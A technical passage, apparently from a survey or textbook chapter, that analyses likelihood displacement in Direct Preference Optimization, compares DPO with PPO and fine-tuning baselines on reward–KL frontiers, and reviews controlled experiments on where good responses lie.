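"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" rules out complications by training models with DPO on one prompt at a time, with one-word answers. Each prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" reduced the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs. This was fairly harmless, because variants such as lower-case "yes" took its place. Training the much smaller OLMo-1B to prefer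 "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained most.

They explain this by how a model computes logits. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector $h$, and stores a vector $W_z$ for each token $z$. The logit of $z$ is the inner product of $h$ and $W_z$, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For one-word answers, DPO moves $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{preferred}}-W_{\text{rejected}}$, which raises the logit of any token whose vector points that way.

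The loss requires "No" to gain on "Never", but an update that does this can raise "Yes" far more than either, as a made-up example with two-entry token vectors shows. Let "No" be (2, 1), "Never" (3, 0) and "Yes" (−2, 1), where the first entry roughly represents negation. The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, 1). A step in that direction changes the logit of "No" by −2 + 1 = −1, that of "Never" by −3 and that of "Yes" by 2 + 1 = +3. Subtracting two similar vectors cancels the meaning they share and leaves a direction that may have little to do with it. In a real model the token vectors also change, which pushes "No" back up, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

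For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure from the hidden vectors, the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. If $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the hidden vectors over the preferred and rejected responses, then

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\lVert H^+\rVert^2,$$

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product. A higher score means more similar responses and, according to the theory, a larger fall for the preferred one. They tested this by training on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The groups with higher scores always had the larger falls, while the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other predicted almost nothing.

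#### A safety failure

Displacement can weaken the behaviour that developers want to strengthen. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, sampled two responses per request, and used DPO to train each model to prefer refusals. The refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals. Training a model to prefer one refusal to another is much like training it to prefer "No" to "Never", and the probability moved to answers that complied.

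Razin and colleagues do not claim that this always happens, and they note that developers have used DPO successfully for general instruction following. Safety was the only aim of training in this experiment, so the usual trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the fall.

### The disagreement about the cause

Ren and Sutherland write that Razin and colleagues' conclusions agree well with their own, but Razin and colleagues see a conflict. They prove that in the simple setting behind the squeezing result, with one-word answers and fixed hidden vectors, DPO can never lower the preferred answer's probability. The penalty on the rejected answer raises every other answer's logit in proportion to that other answer's probability, but raising the preferred answer lowers those logits by the same amounts. The two effects cancel, so only the preferred logit rises and only the rejected one falls. Squeezing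 alone therefore can't explain why preferred responses become less likely.

This objection is sound for one-word answers but weaker for longer text. Once two responses differ in a word, the model predicts their later tokens from different contexts, so the upward and downward pushes no longer act on the same logits. Squeezing can then occur in the contexts along the rejected response. Whether it spreads to the preferred response depends on how similarly the model represents the two, which Razin and colleagues measure. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect is more complicated than their proof when both pushes act over many tokens. The two accounts probably describe different parts of one process, with squeezing explaining the growing peak and similarity explaining which pairs do the most damage.

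*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports another argument, which concludes that DPO inevitably lowers the probability of preferred responses. The average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the reference model's own responses equals minus a KL divergence, so it can't be positive. Some fall in this average is unavoidable, but it covers preferred and rejected responses together, so the preferred responses don't have to become less likely. Preferred-only fine-tuning with ideal data is a counterexample, since it makes preferred responses more likely on average.

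### Repairs that change the data or the starting point

Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to make the rejected responses more likely before penalising them. They first fine-tune the model on both responses in each pair and then run DPO as usual. They compared the resulting model with one that was first fine-tuned only on the preferred responses, using two language models as judges.

| Passes of DPO | Win rate, judged by ChatGPT | Win rate, judged by Claude |
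|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The new model was slightly worse before DPO, as expected after training on rejected responses, but it was better after DPO. The judges disagree considerably about how much better.

Razin and colleagues instead remove the pairs that cause displacement. In the refusal experiment, they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity, and refusal rates rose instead of falling. Adding an ordinary supervised fine-tuning term for the preferred response also prevented the fall but raised refusals less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but the problem returned when they kept more. Filtering this way wastes at least 85% of the labels, and Razin and colleagues leave open whether it helps in general instruction following.

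### Repairs that limit the push

Several methods change the loss so that it stops pushing on responses that have already become unlikely. *Negative Preference Optimization*, a 2024 method for making a model forget particular training texts, has no preferred responses at all and minimises

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

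Its gradient is that of $\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ multiplied by a weight, which starts at 1 and drops to $2/(1+e^{\beta d})$ once the log-probability has fallen by $d$ nats. With $\beta=0.1$, the weight is 0.24 after a fall of 20 nats and 0.0001 after 100. If each step lowers the log-probability in proportion to this weight, the total fall grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. With a constant weight, it would grow in direct proportion to the number of steps. The probability can still collapse toward zero, but it takes far longer.

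The pairwise cringe loss, from 2023, controls which tokens gain the probability taken from the rejected response. For each token of that response, it draws an alternative from the model's most likely tokens and trains the model to prefer it. Drawing from likely tokens keeps the text plausible, but it also favours tokens that were already likely, whether or not they lead to a good response. A gate reduces the loss on pairs that the model already separates by a wide margin.

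More recent work makes the penalty depend directly on how likely the rejected response currently is. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, multiply the rejected response's term in the DPO loss by

$$g=\sigma\big(50\,(s-0.10)\big),$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of the model's probabilities for the tokens in that response. The gate is 0.99 when the mean is 0.2, 0.5 when it is 0.1, and 0.08 when it is 0.05. It never falls below 0.007. For very unlikely rejected responses, the loss therefore does little except raise the preferred response. This restores the property of the 2019 penalty that the DPO paper's version had lost.

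They compared it with other fixes on Pythia-410M and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. IPO and Cal-DPO change the DPO loss to aim for a fixed target instead of rewarding an ever wider gap. DPO-Shift weakens the rejected term equally for all pairs. The table shows changes in log-probability during preference training.

| Method | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses | Gap between preferred and rejected |
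|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | −27.6 | +14.5 |
| Fine-tuning on both responses, then DPO | −12.2 | −20.3 | +8.9 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.6 | −25.1 | +14.8 |
| IPO | −1.0 | −7.8 | +8.5 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.0 | −3.0 | +7.8 |
| Gated DPO | +1.2 | −1.4 | +8.5 |

The gate worked best, but IPO and Cal-DPO prevented most of the fall in probability without one. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving the loss function a stopping point. Ren and Sutherland's remedy did not help the preferred responses here, but it did slow the fall in probability of unrelated ones.

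How much this matters varies by model. On the same dataset, plain DPO lowered the log-probability of the preferred responses by 6.2 nats for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but by only 0.06 for a LLaMA model of the same size. Higher probability for stored responses also doesn't guarantee better answers. Mouiche and Bahi checked this by having GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 compare gated and ungated models' answers to 30 prompts. The gated models had win rates between 52.0% and 68.7% across all 32 comparisons. However, with 30 prompts, the standard error of a single win rate is about nine percentage points, and the comparisons are not independent because they share prompts and models.

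Other proposals reduce the push. Bounded-DPO caps the influence of the rejected response, and ACPO, a 2026 method for models that process images and text, scales the rejected response's term during training. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis of squeezing to GRPO and proposes a score that identifies harmful tokens before each update.

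## Evaluation with a known reward

When people supply the preferences, a disappointing result is hard to interpret, because the labels, the reward model, the training or the final judge could be the cause. Researchers can remove much of this uncertainty by choosing a reward function that can score any response. They use it to label the pairs, hide it from the learner, and then grade the trained model with it. Gao and colleagues used their gold reward model this way for best-of-N sampling. For the other methods, the best-known test is a 2023 experiment in which Rafailov and colleagues rewarded positive film reviews.

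### Reward against KL divergence

Most methods can raise their average reward by moving further from the reference model, so a high average reward alone doesn't show that a method is good. In the three-response example, where A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the optimal model has an average reward of 1.35 at $\beta=1$ and 1.76 at $\beta=0.5$. Each model is the best possible for its penalty, so the difference comes only from the choice of $\beta$.

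Researchers therefore plot average reward against KL divergence and call the highest reward a method reaches at each divergence its frontier. The best possible frontier comes from $\pi^*$, the optimum that PPO and DPO share. No model can have the same divergence as $\pi^*$ but a higher reward, because it would then score higher on the objective that $\pi^*$ maximises. The slope of this frontier at any point is the value of $\beta$ that produces that point. Smaller values of $\beta$ let the model move further from the reference, so each extra nat of divergence adds less reward.

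| Model in the example | Average reward | KL divergence (nats) | Highest reward possible at that divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Preferred-only fine-tuning | 1.11 | 0.14 | 1.13 |
| Best-of-4 | 1.53 | 0.56 | 1.55 |
| Unlikelihood training, α = 0.3 | 1.46 | 0.57 | 1.55 |
| Always C | 2.00 | 1.61 | 2.00 |

Preferred-only fine-tuning gains reward efficiently here relative to its divergence from the reference model, but it yields only one combination of reward and divergence, with a reward far below the maximum. Unlikelihood training reaches a higher reward but does so less efficiently.

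For real models, some papers report the total divergence for a response and others report the average per token, so readers have to check the unit before comparing graphs.

### The film-review experiment

Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-large, a small language model from 2019, on IMDb film reviews and used the result as the reference model. Each prompt was the first two to eight tokens of a review, and the task was to continue it with positive sentiment. A separate, pre-trained sentiment classifier provided the true reward. The team used larger models than is usual for this task because the smaller ones wrote poor text and gave somewhat inaccurate rewards.

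The reference model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 prompts. These formed six pairs per prompt, or 150,000 in total, and the classifier's scores determined the winner of each pair. For ordinary PPO, the team also trained a reward model on these pairs for three passes, starting from GPT-2-large, and kept the version most accurate on held-out pairs.

| Method | What it learned from | What the team varied |
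|---|---|---|
| Preferred-only fine-tuning | Preferred continuations | Random seed |
| Unlikelihood training | Both continuations in each pair | α = 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 1 |
| DPO | Both continuations in each pair | β = 0.05, 0.1, 1, 5 |
| PPO | The learned reward model | Target KL of 3, 6, 9, 12 nats |
| PPO with the true reward | The classifier's own scores | Target KL of 3, 6, 9, 12 nats |

One version of PPO with the true reward used a software library's default settings, and the other used normalised rewards and further tuning. The sweep had 22 runs, which leaves only two for preferred-only fine-tuning if all three PPO versions used all four targets. The team measured each model's average reward and whole-response KL divergence on test prompts every 100 training steps until training converged.

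DPO had the highest reward at every level of divergence, and it beat PPO even when PPO had access to the true reward. Rafailov and colleagues discuss only the comparison between DPO and PPO, and do not say how preferred-only fine-tuning, unlikelihood training and PPO rank against each other.

### What the simple methods could have reached

The sweep could not properly trace a frontier for preferred-only fine-tuning, because changing the random seed does not move the method's ideal target, which lies within 0.19 nats of the reference model. Any much larger divergence in a run came from limited data or imperfect training rather than a stronger push towards positive reviews. DPO's advantage at several nats is therefore over a method that was not designed to diverge that far from the reference model.

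The same data could have supported a stronger baseline. Because the classifier made no labelling mistakes and the team compared all six pairs, the labels give the full order of the four continuations. Fine-tuning only on the one that won all three of its comparisons would train the model to approximate best-of-4. Best-of-4 has a divergence of up to 0.64 nats from the reference model and wins 80% of comparisons with it, instead of 67%. Larger groups of continuations would extend the frontier.

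Unlikelihood training did have a setting that mattered, but its results depend on when training stops. For each prompt, the best continuation appears three times as the preferred one, the second-best twice, the third once and the worst never. After subtracting $\alpha$ for each loss, their total weights in the objective are

$$3,\qquad 2-\alpha,\qquad 1-2\alpha,\qquad -3\alpha.$$

The worst continuation has a negative weight at every $\alpha$ in the sweep, so the objective has no finite optimum. The third continuation has zero weight at $\alpha=0.5$ and a negative weight at $\alpha=1$. Frequent evaluation helped because it recorded the model before the penalty had changed it too much.

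#### Where best-of-N would lie

The sweep did not include best-of-N sampling, but the earlier formula gives its divergence. Best-of-N would need about 54 samples to reach 3 nats, PPO's lowest target, and about 1,100 to reach 6 nats. If the classifier selected the samples, best-of-54 would already win 98% of comparisons with the reference model.

The average reward is harder to interpret because it depends on how the reference model's scores are distributed. The table shows three hypothetical cases in which the reward ranges from 0 to 1 and the classifier selects the response.

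| Scores of the reference model's responses | One sample | Best-of-2 (0.19 nats) | Best-of-4 (0.64 nats) | Best-of-16 (1.84 nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Half near 1, half near 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| A tenth near 1, the rest near 0 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.81 |

The team already had four scored continuations per prompt, so finding the real values for two and four samples would have taken almost no extra computation. A learned reward model would do somewhat worse than these figures.

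The hypothetical cases also suggest that the task may not need much divergence. Suppose half of the reference model's continuations are clearly positive. A model that returned only those, in their original proportions, would have a near-perfect reward at a divergence of $\log 2\approx0.69$ nats. If a tenth were positive, it would need 2.3 nats. In either case, most of the divergence of a model at 9 or 12 nats comes from changes that don't increase the reward. A method that looks inefficient on this graph may therefore be good at producing positive reviews but also change the text in ways that don't affect the classifier's score.

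### Why PPO lost with the true reward

PPO with the true reward had better information than DPO. It received an exact score for every continuation it generated, while DPO received only a label showing which of two stored continuations had scored higher. A pair with scores of 0.51 and 0.49 got the same label as a pair with scores of 0.99 and 0.01.

PPO also had the right objective. The model that maximises the true reward minus a KL penalty lies on the best possible frontier of reward against KL, so no method could have beaten a version of PPO that fully maximised this objective, except through sampling error or differences between the training and test prompts. DPO's lead therefore means PPO did not reach its optimum, and a more accurate reward model would not have closed the gap. Zhang and Ranganath found the same kind of failure when they gave PPO the judge's own preferences and its win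 rate did not improve.

Rafailov and colleagues suggest a reason. They rewrite the objective for one prompt as the average of

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for every response to the prompt, so removing it does not change which model is best, but it does make the updates noisier. If a prompt starts with praise and nearly all of its continuations score about 0.9, an update without this term makes every sampled continuation more likely. The small differences between continuations emerge only over many samples. Subtracting the typical score for the prompt makes those differences visible immediately.

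Developers usually train a second network to estimate this typical score, which can be difficult. Earlier projects instead used the reward of a human-written response, an estimate from a single sample. DPO doesn't need an estimate because the term cancels when it compares two responses to the same prompt. This explanation is plausible, but the film-review experiment didn't test it separately from other possible problems with PPO.

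The result is strong evidence that these PPO runs were poorly optimised. It is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because it comes from one small model and two 2023 implementations, and the inventors of DPO did the tuning.

### Later uses of the test

A follow-up soon showed that DPO's frontier could be improved. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, changed the DPO loss to

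$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\Delta\big),\qquad \Delta=\log\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

so that the required lead depends on how much better the preferred response is. On their reward scale, which runs from 0 to 2, a clearly positive and a clearly negative review differ by almost 2, and the offset is about 0.69. Two positive reviews that differ by 0.05 have an offset of −3. At the start of training, the first pair has a weight of 0.67 and the second 0.05, whereas plain DPO gives both 0.5. The new loss therefore mostly ignores pairs in which the two responses are about equally good.

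Amini and colleagues also used GPT-2-large, but with a different classifier and only two continuations per prompt. They trained with 14 values of $\beta$, sampled twice from each model, and looked for the results that no other result beat on both reward and divergence. With 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, all of these came from the new method, and with 7,500 pairs 66% did. The comparison is not quite even, because the new method used the size of the difference in reward, which ordinary preference labels do not contain. The count also does not show how large the advantage was. Still, the results show that DPO's frontier, which ranked first in 2023, was not the best possible.

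More recent papers have mostly used parts of the test to study other questions. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) stays closest to the original, with the same language model, classifier and whole-response KL divergence. It keeps DPO as the training method and varies which 175 pairs the model learns from, one per prompt. Each point on its graph is the final model from one run, while the 2023 graph also includes models from partway through training.

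*PITA* (2025) applies preferences while the model generates text. It uses the classifier's raw output as the reward and measures divergence per token on 5,000 test prompts. PITA performed best among the methods that learned only from preferences. *PITA* separately discusses Q#, which has direct access to a sentiment classifier, and explains that learning an equally good preference function would take much more data. Information about the true reward was therefore an advantage in this setting, although it had not been enough for PPO to beat DPO.

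*Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) starts from a DPO-trained model and adjusts its internal state during generation. The paper reports results for four versions on 2,048 test prompts at one adjustment strength.

| Version | Average reward | KL divergence per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Controller trained on the DPO model, one component | 0.9155 | 0.0238 |
| Transferred controller, one component | 0.9405 | 0.0279 |
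| Transferred controller, both components | 0.9453 | 0.0332 |
| Controller trained on the DPO model, both components | 0.9626 | 0.0432 |

One of the four has the clearly highest reward, but every increase in reward comes with an increase in divergence, so none is better than another on both measures. The paper therefore does not claim that either the one-component or the two-component version is better at equal divergence.

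Other papers keep the film reviews but drop the known reward. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) uses GPT-4 to judge how often a model's output beats the dataset's preferred response, and reports that its own method does better than DPO and IPO. Feng and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, trained models on 22,500 IMDb pairs and asked 107 volunteers to choose among the outputs of four methods. The volunteers chose DPO 24.8% of the time, supervised fine-tuning 12.4%, and the paper's own method 42.7%. Without a measure of divergence, DPO's lead over supervised fine-tuning gives no information about the frontier.

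None of these experiments repeats the comparison of all five methods. Some support the narrower finding that DPO improves on the model it starts from, and several report methods that improve on DPO. The claim that DPO beats preferred-only fine-tuning, unlikelihood training and both kinds of PPO on the reward frontier still depends mainly on the 22 runs from 2023.

### One trait and no disagreement

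A sentiment classifier rewards one narrow trait. A continuation can be repetitive or contradict itself and still get a high score if it sounds enthusiastic. The KL penalty discourages such text only indirectly, because the reference model rarely writes it. Good answers to real questions must satisfy several requirements at once, and a method that makes text more cheerful might not handle conflicts between them.

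The labels are also less noisy than human ones. People disagree with each other and make mistakes, especially when two responses are close in quality, but the classifier always picks the response with the higher score. The earlier calculations showed that mistakes in 20% of pairs shrink the gain from preferred-only fine-tuning, but also keep DPO from widening the gap between two responses indefinitely. A ranking of the methods based on noiseless labels therefore might not hold for noisy ones.

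The "true" reward depends on the researcher's choices. Studies have used different classifiers and put their outputs on different scales, so an average reward of 0.9 in one paper doesn't necessarily mean the same as 0.9 in another, even when both use IMDb reviews.

### Reward or win rate

Zhang and Ranganath raise a more fundamental objection to grading by average reward. They argue that preference data alone justifies only win rate or transformed versions of it. Any claim about how much better the winner was needs a further assumption.

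There is a good reply when the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. The log-odds that $y$ beats $y'$ are then exactly $r(x,y)-r(x,y')$. Averaging over responses from the trained model and the reference model gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{P(y\succ y'\mid x)}{1-P(y\succ y'\mid x)}\right]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r(x,y')].$$

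The last term does not depend on the trained model, so average reward equals a constant plus a version of win rate in which each winning probability is converted to log-odds. Zhang and Ranganath acknowledge this equivalence but point out that real preferences need not follow the Bradley–Terry model.

The film-review labels do not follow it either, because the higher-scoring response always wins. This makes the log-odds infinite, so the average on the left has no meaningful value. Researchers could fix this by drawing each label at random, with probabilities set by the rewards. If the reward is the log-odds of positive sentiment, and the classifier gives two reviews probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, their odds are 9 and 1.5, so the first review should win 6 out of 7 times. Labels drawn this way would include some realistic disagreement and justify average reward as a measure.

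Even when the reward is known, average reward and win rate can rank two models differently. Suppose that win probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry model and the opponent's responses always have reward 0. A model whose responses all have reward 1 wins 73% of comparisons. A model whose responses have reward 4 half the time and −1 the other half has a higher average reward (1.5) but wins only 63%, because win probability levels off as the lead in reward grows. Which model is better depends on whether the excellent answers make up for the poor ones, and neither metric settles that.

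Another defence of the film-review test is that the researchers chose the reward, so they can check whether a method reaches a known goal without inferring that goal from preferences. This is a fair defence of comparing DPO with PPO trained on the true reward, since PPO received the actual scores. It is less convincing for two methods that learned only from noiseless labels. Those labels rank the responses but don't show how much their rewards differ, so a higher average reward may partly reflect a lucky match with the classifier's scale.

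Reporting win rate as well would require no new labels, because the classifier can compare samples from the two models. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, calculated that a DPO-trained model beat its reference model 68.1% of the time on IMDb prompts. This is barely above 66.7%, the maximum for preferred-only fine-tuning. However, the result comes from a single DPO model, which they trained to test ways of estimating win rates, not to find the highest win rate DPO could reach.

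Their estimators address a practical problem, which is to find a new model's win rate from old comparisons when no classifier is available. If both responses in each pair come from the reference model, the win rate equals

$$\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w)}\left[\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\right].$$

In the three-response example, C is the preferred response in 36% of pairs, and a model that always returns C makes it five times as likely. The formula gives ½ × 0.36 × 5 = 0.90, the correct win rate. With real text, a few pairs can have very large ratios, which make the estimate noisy. Xu and colleagues therefore combine the ratios with a model that predicts preferences. Given enough data, the combined estimate is accurate if either the reference probabilities or the predicted preferences are right.

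Because the true win rate was known, they could test this claim by breaking each part. They replaced the predicted preferences with random numbers, the reference model with one that had not learned from film reviews, or both. When both parts were wrong, the error hardly fell after 800 pairs. It was much smaller when at least one part was right, and close to zero at 1,500 pairs when both were.

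## Controlled tasks that vary where good responses lie

The film-review test compared the methods on a single task. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compares them on tasks that differ in how often the reference model gives a high-reward response and in whether the preference pairs contain such responses. Its language models date from 2023 and are weak by current standards, but most of the experiments are about how training moves probability between responses, which depends less on the model's strength.

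### Three features of a training method

They describe each method by three features: on-policy sampling, a negative gradient, and sample reuse (making more than one update with the same fresh response).

| Method | On-policy sampling | Sample reuse | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforce | Yes | No | Yes |
| DPO and IPO | No | – | Yes |
| Preferred-only fine-tuning | No | – | No |
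| Training once on best-of-N outputs | No | – | No |
| Repeated training on best-of-N outputs | Yes | Yes | No |

Reward-weighted regression (RWR) has the same features as training on best-of-N outputs, but it keeps every response and weights it by $e^{r/\beta}$. Unlikelihood training would be in the same row as DPO. Best-of-N sampling doesn't belong in the table because it doesn't change the model's weights.

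Comparing two rows does not always isolate one feature. DPO has a negative gradient that preferred-only fine-tuning lacks, but it also differs in its reference model, shrinking weight and target distribution.

### A ten-token bandit problem

A bandit problem is a one-step choice among options whose rewards the learner must discover. Tajwar and colleagues built a version in which the prompt is one of 100 tokens and the response is a sequence of ten tokens. Each token has a score, and the reward is the average of the ten scores. They used the true reward throughout, so errors in a reward model could not affect the results.

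The first of the two reward functions peaks at token 70 and the second at token 20, while the reference model's distribution is centred near token 15. Judging by that distribution, token 70 is about an eighth as likely as the central token, and token 20 is 94% as likely. These ratios multiply over ten independent tokens, so the best response under the first reward is about two billion times less likely than ten copies of the central token, and the best response under the second is about half as likely.

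Tajwar and colleagues trained a transformer with 0.9 million parameters on ten responses per prompt, all drawn from the reference model beforehand. Training on the best of the ten worked better when the peak was at token 20 than when it was at token 70, but IPO did better in both cases. They then added a penalty to the best-of-ten loss:

$$-\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{best}}\mid x)+\beta\sum_{y_j\neq y_{\text{best}}}\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x),$$

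usually with $\beta=1$. The penalty greatly improved the result for both rewards and brought it close to IPO's. This is the cleanest evidence in the study for the value of a negative gradient, because nothing else about the method changed.

The new loss is a form of unlikelihood training, and it can fall without limit. Tajwar and colleagues therefore penalised a response only while its probability was above a threshold. With this threshold, unlikelihood training, which had produced repetitive Reddit summaries, became competitive, at least on this small problem.

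The advantage of a negative gradient was smaller when the peak was at token 20. In a simpler version with one-token responses, training on the best of ten responses beat IPO with the same reward. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that imitation works well enough when there are few possible responses.

Fresh samples helped too. In repeated training on best-of-N outputs with a fixed total number of samples, learning was faster with small, frequent batches than with large, infrequent ones. Stale samples slowed learning a lot when the peak was at token 70, but much less when it was at token 20.

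### Rewards that depend on length

The next three tasks used language models and a reward based only on response length. Methods that needed a reward model had to learn one from the preference pairs.

| Task | Highest reward | How common such responses are under the reference model | How common they are in the preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min Length | The shortest response | Rare | Rare |
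| Mode Length | The average length, 203 | Common | Common |
| Skew Length | The shortest response | Rare | Common |

For Skew Length, Tajwar and colleagues cut 95% of the responses in the pairs to short random lengths and left the other 5% as the reference model generated them.

On Min Length, DPO produced much shorter responses than preferred-only fine-tuning and offline RWR, and it also beat them on Skew Length. On Mode Length, all three performed about equally well, as did PPO and the other on-policy methods. The table below gives final results for the tasks where good responses were rare under the reference model, with the reported variation after each ± sign. The maximum bandit reward is 1, and shorter responses are better in the other two columns.

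| Method | Bandit reward, peak at token 70 | Length, Min Length | Length, Skew Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO or IPO | 0.82 ± 0.04 | 1.0 ± 0.0 | 11.8 ± 14.0 |
| PPO | 0.92 ± 0.01 | 20.5 ± 25.4 | 15.8 ± 11.1 |
| On-policy RWR | 0.88 ± 0.01 | 65.5 ± 36.7 | 15.8 ± 9.3 |
| On-policy DPO or IPO | 0.92 ± 0.01 | 1.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

For the last row, they sampled several responses from the current model, ranked them with the reward model (or the true reward in the bandit problem), and trained on the resulting pairs. Combining fresh samples with a contrastive loss did at least as well as every other method in each column. The evidence for on-policy sampling by itself is weaker. Offline DPO matched on-policy DPO on Min Length, and its average was better than PPO's on both length tasks, though the variation is too large to rank offline DPO and PPO with confidence. On-policy RWR, which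 has no negative gradient, did worst on Min Length.

Preferred-only fine-tuning could not have done well on Min Length however long it trained. If both responses in a pair come from the reference model, the method trains the model to imitate the shorter of two samples, and the typical response of a perfectly trained model is at the 29th percentile of the original lengths. Training on the shortest of ten would lower that to the 7th percentile, which is still far from zero. DPO's objective does not impose this limit, which explains much of its advantage.

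That limit does not apply to Skew Length, where the preferred responses were already very short. If Tajwar and colleagues shortened the two responses in a pair independently, only one pair in 400 had two full-length responses. Imitation should therefore have shortened the model's responses a lot, but DPO shortened them more. DPO had also gone further than imitation would when Geng and colleagues trained a model to prefer three section headings to two, and the model produced 81.

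In two of these tasks, the ideal response is empty. These two measure how far a method can move a model towards a rare kind of response, and a method that does well on them could still produce a model that writes badly.

#### How fresh the samples must be

Tajwar and colleagues varied the number of responses PPO sampled in each batch from 64 to 256, while keeping the size of each update fixed. Smaller batches produced shorter responses on Min Length, and their advantage in reward-model score was larger on Skew Length. Batch size made almost no difference on Mode Length.

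Reusing samples was less harmful. On Min Length, PPO performed about as well with eight passes over each batch of samples as with one. Repeated training on best-of-N outputs improved with two passes but got worse with many. PPO limits the influence of responses that have become unlikely under the current model. The best-of-N loss does not, so it keeps pulling the model back towards the older version that generated them.

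### Preference data with a learned judge

The largest experiments used AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human feedback, and the UltraFeedback dataset. For AlpacaFarm, the reference model was Pythia-1.4B, which wrote two responses to each prompt. A reward model trained to reflect human preferences labelled the pairs and graded the results. For UltraFeedback, the reference model was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on GPT-3.5's answers. Stronger and weaker models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, wrote the pairs, which therefore covered a wider range of responses than the reference model would give. A 13-billion-parameter reward model graded the results.

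DPO raised the average reward more than preferred-only fine-tuning on both datasets. On AlpacaFarm, Reinforce and on-policy RWR also did better with fresher samples. Tajwar and colleagues did not compare PPO directly with these methods here, but they cite the benchmark's published results, in which PPO and offline DPO ranked highest and preferred-only fine-tuning did not beat ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

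Nobody can observe where the best responses lie in tasks like these. Tajwar and colleagues assume the best responses are rare under the reference model, because earlier work found that preference labels favour much longer responses. This assumption is plausible, but relying on it makes these experiments a weaker test of their explanation than the length tasks, where they chose where the best responses would lie.

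They also tracked the probabilities of both responses in each pair. Preferred-only fine-tuning raised both probabilities on both datasets. DPO lowered both on AlpacaFarm, but on UltraFeedback it raised the preferred response's probability and lowered the rejected one's. The UltraFeedback responses differed more from each other, which fits Razin and colleagues' finding that pairs of similar responses cause the largest falls in probability. But the model used with UltraFeedback was also five times as large, so the comparison can't separate the two possible causes.

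### Mode-covering and mode-seeking objectives

Tajwar and colleagues attribute their results to the direction of the KL divergence that each method minimises. Let $q$ be a target distribution and $p$ the model's. The forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, averages over the target's responses and is large when the model assigns very low probability to a response that is common under the target. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, averages over the model's own responses and is large when the model often gives a response that is rare under the target.

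Suppose there are four possible responses. The first and fourth are good, and the target gives each a probability of 0.48. The second and third are bad, and the target gives each 0.02. Suppose also that the model can take only one of two forms.

| Model | Probabilities of the four responses | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| Concentrated | 0.94, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 1.20 | 0.57 |

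Minimising the forward divergence selects the spread-out model, which covers both peaks (or modes) of the target but gives a bad response half the time. Minimising the reverse divergence selects the concentrated model, which gives a bad response only 4% of the time but almost never gives the second good response. This is why the forward divergence is called "mode-covering" and the reverse divergence "mode-seeking".

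Preferred-only fine-tuning and training on best-of-N outputs minimise a forward divergence. PPO minimises the reverse divergence from $\pi^*$, as shown by the rewritten objective in the first section. DPO minimises neither, but Tajwar and colleagues argue that it behaves like a mode-seeking method, because the squeezing effect moves probability to responses that are already likely. Their formal result for such methods is fairly weak. They prove that there is always some set of pairs for which a negative gradient widens the gap between preferred and rejected responses at least as much as training without one, but they don't show that this holds for ordinary preference pairs.

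#### How quickly probability moves

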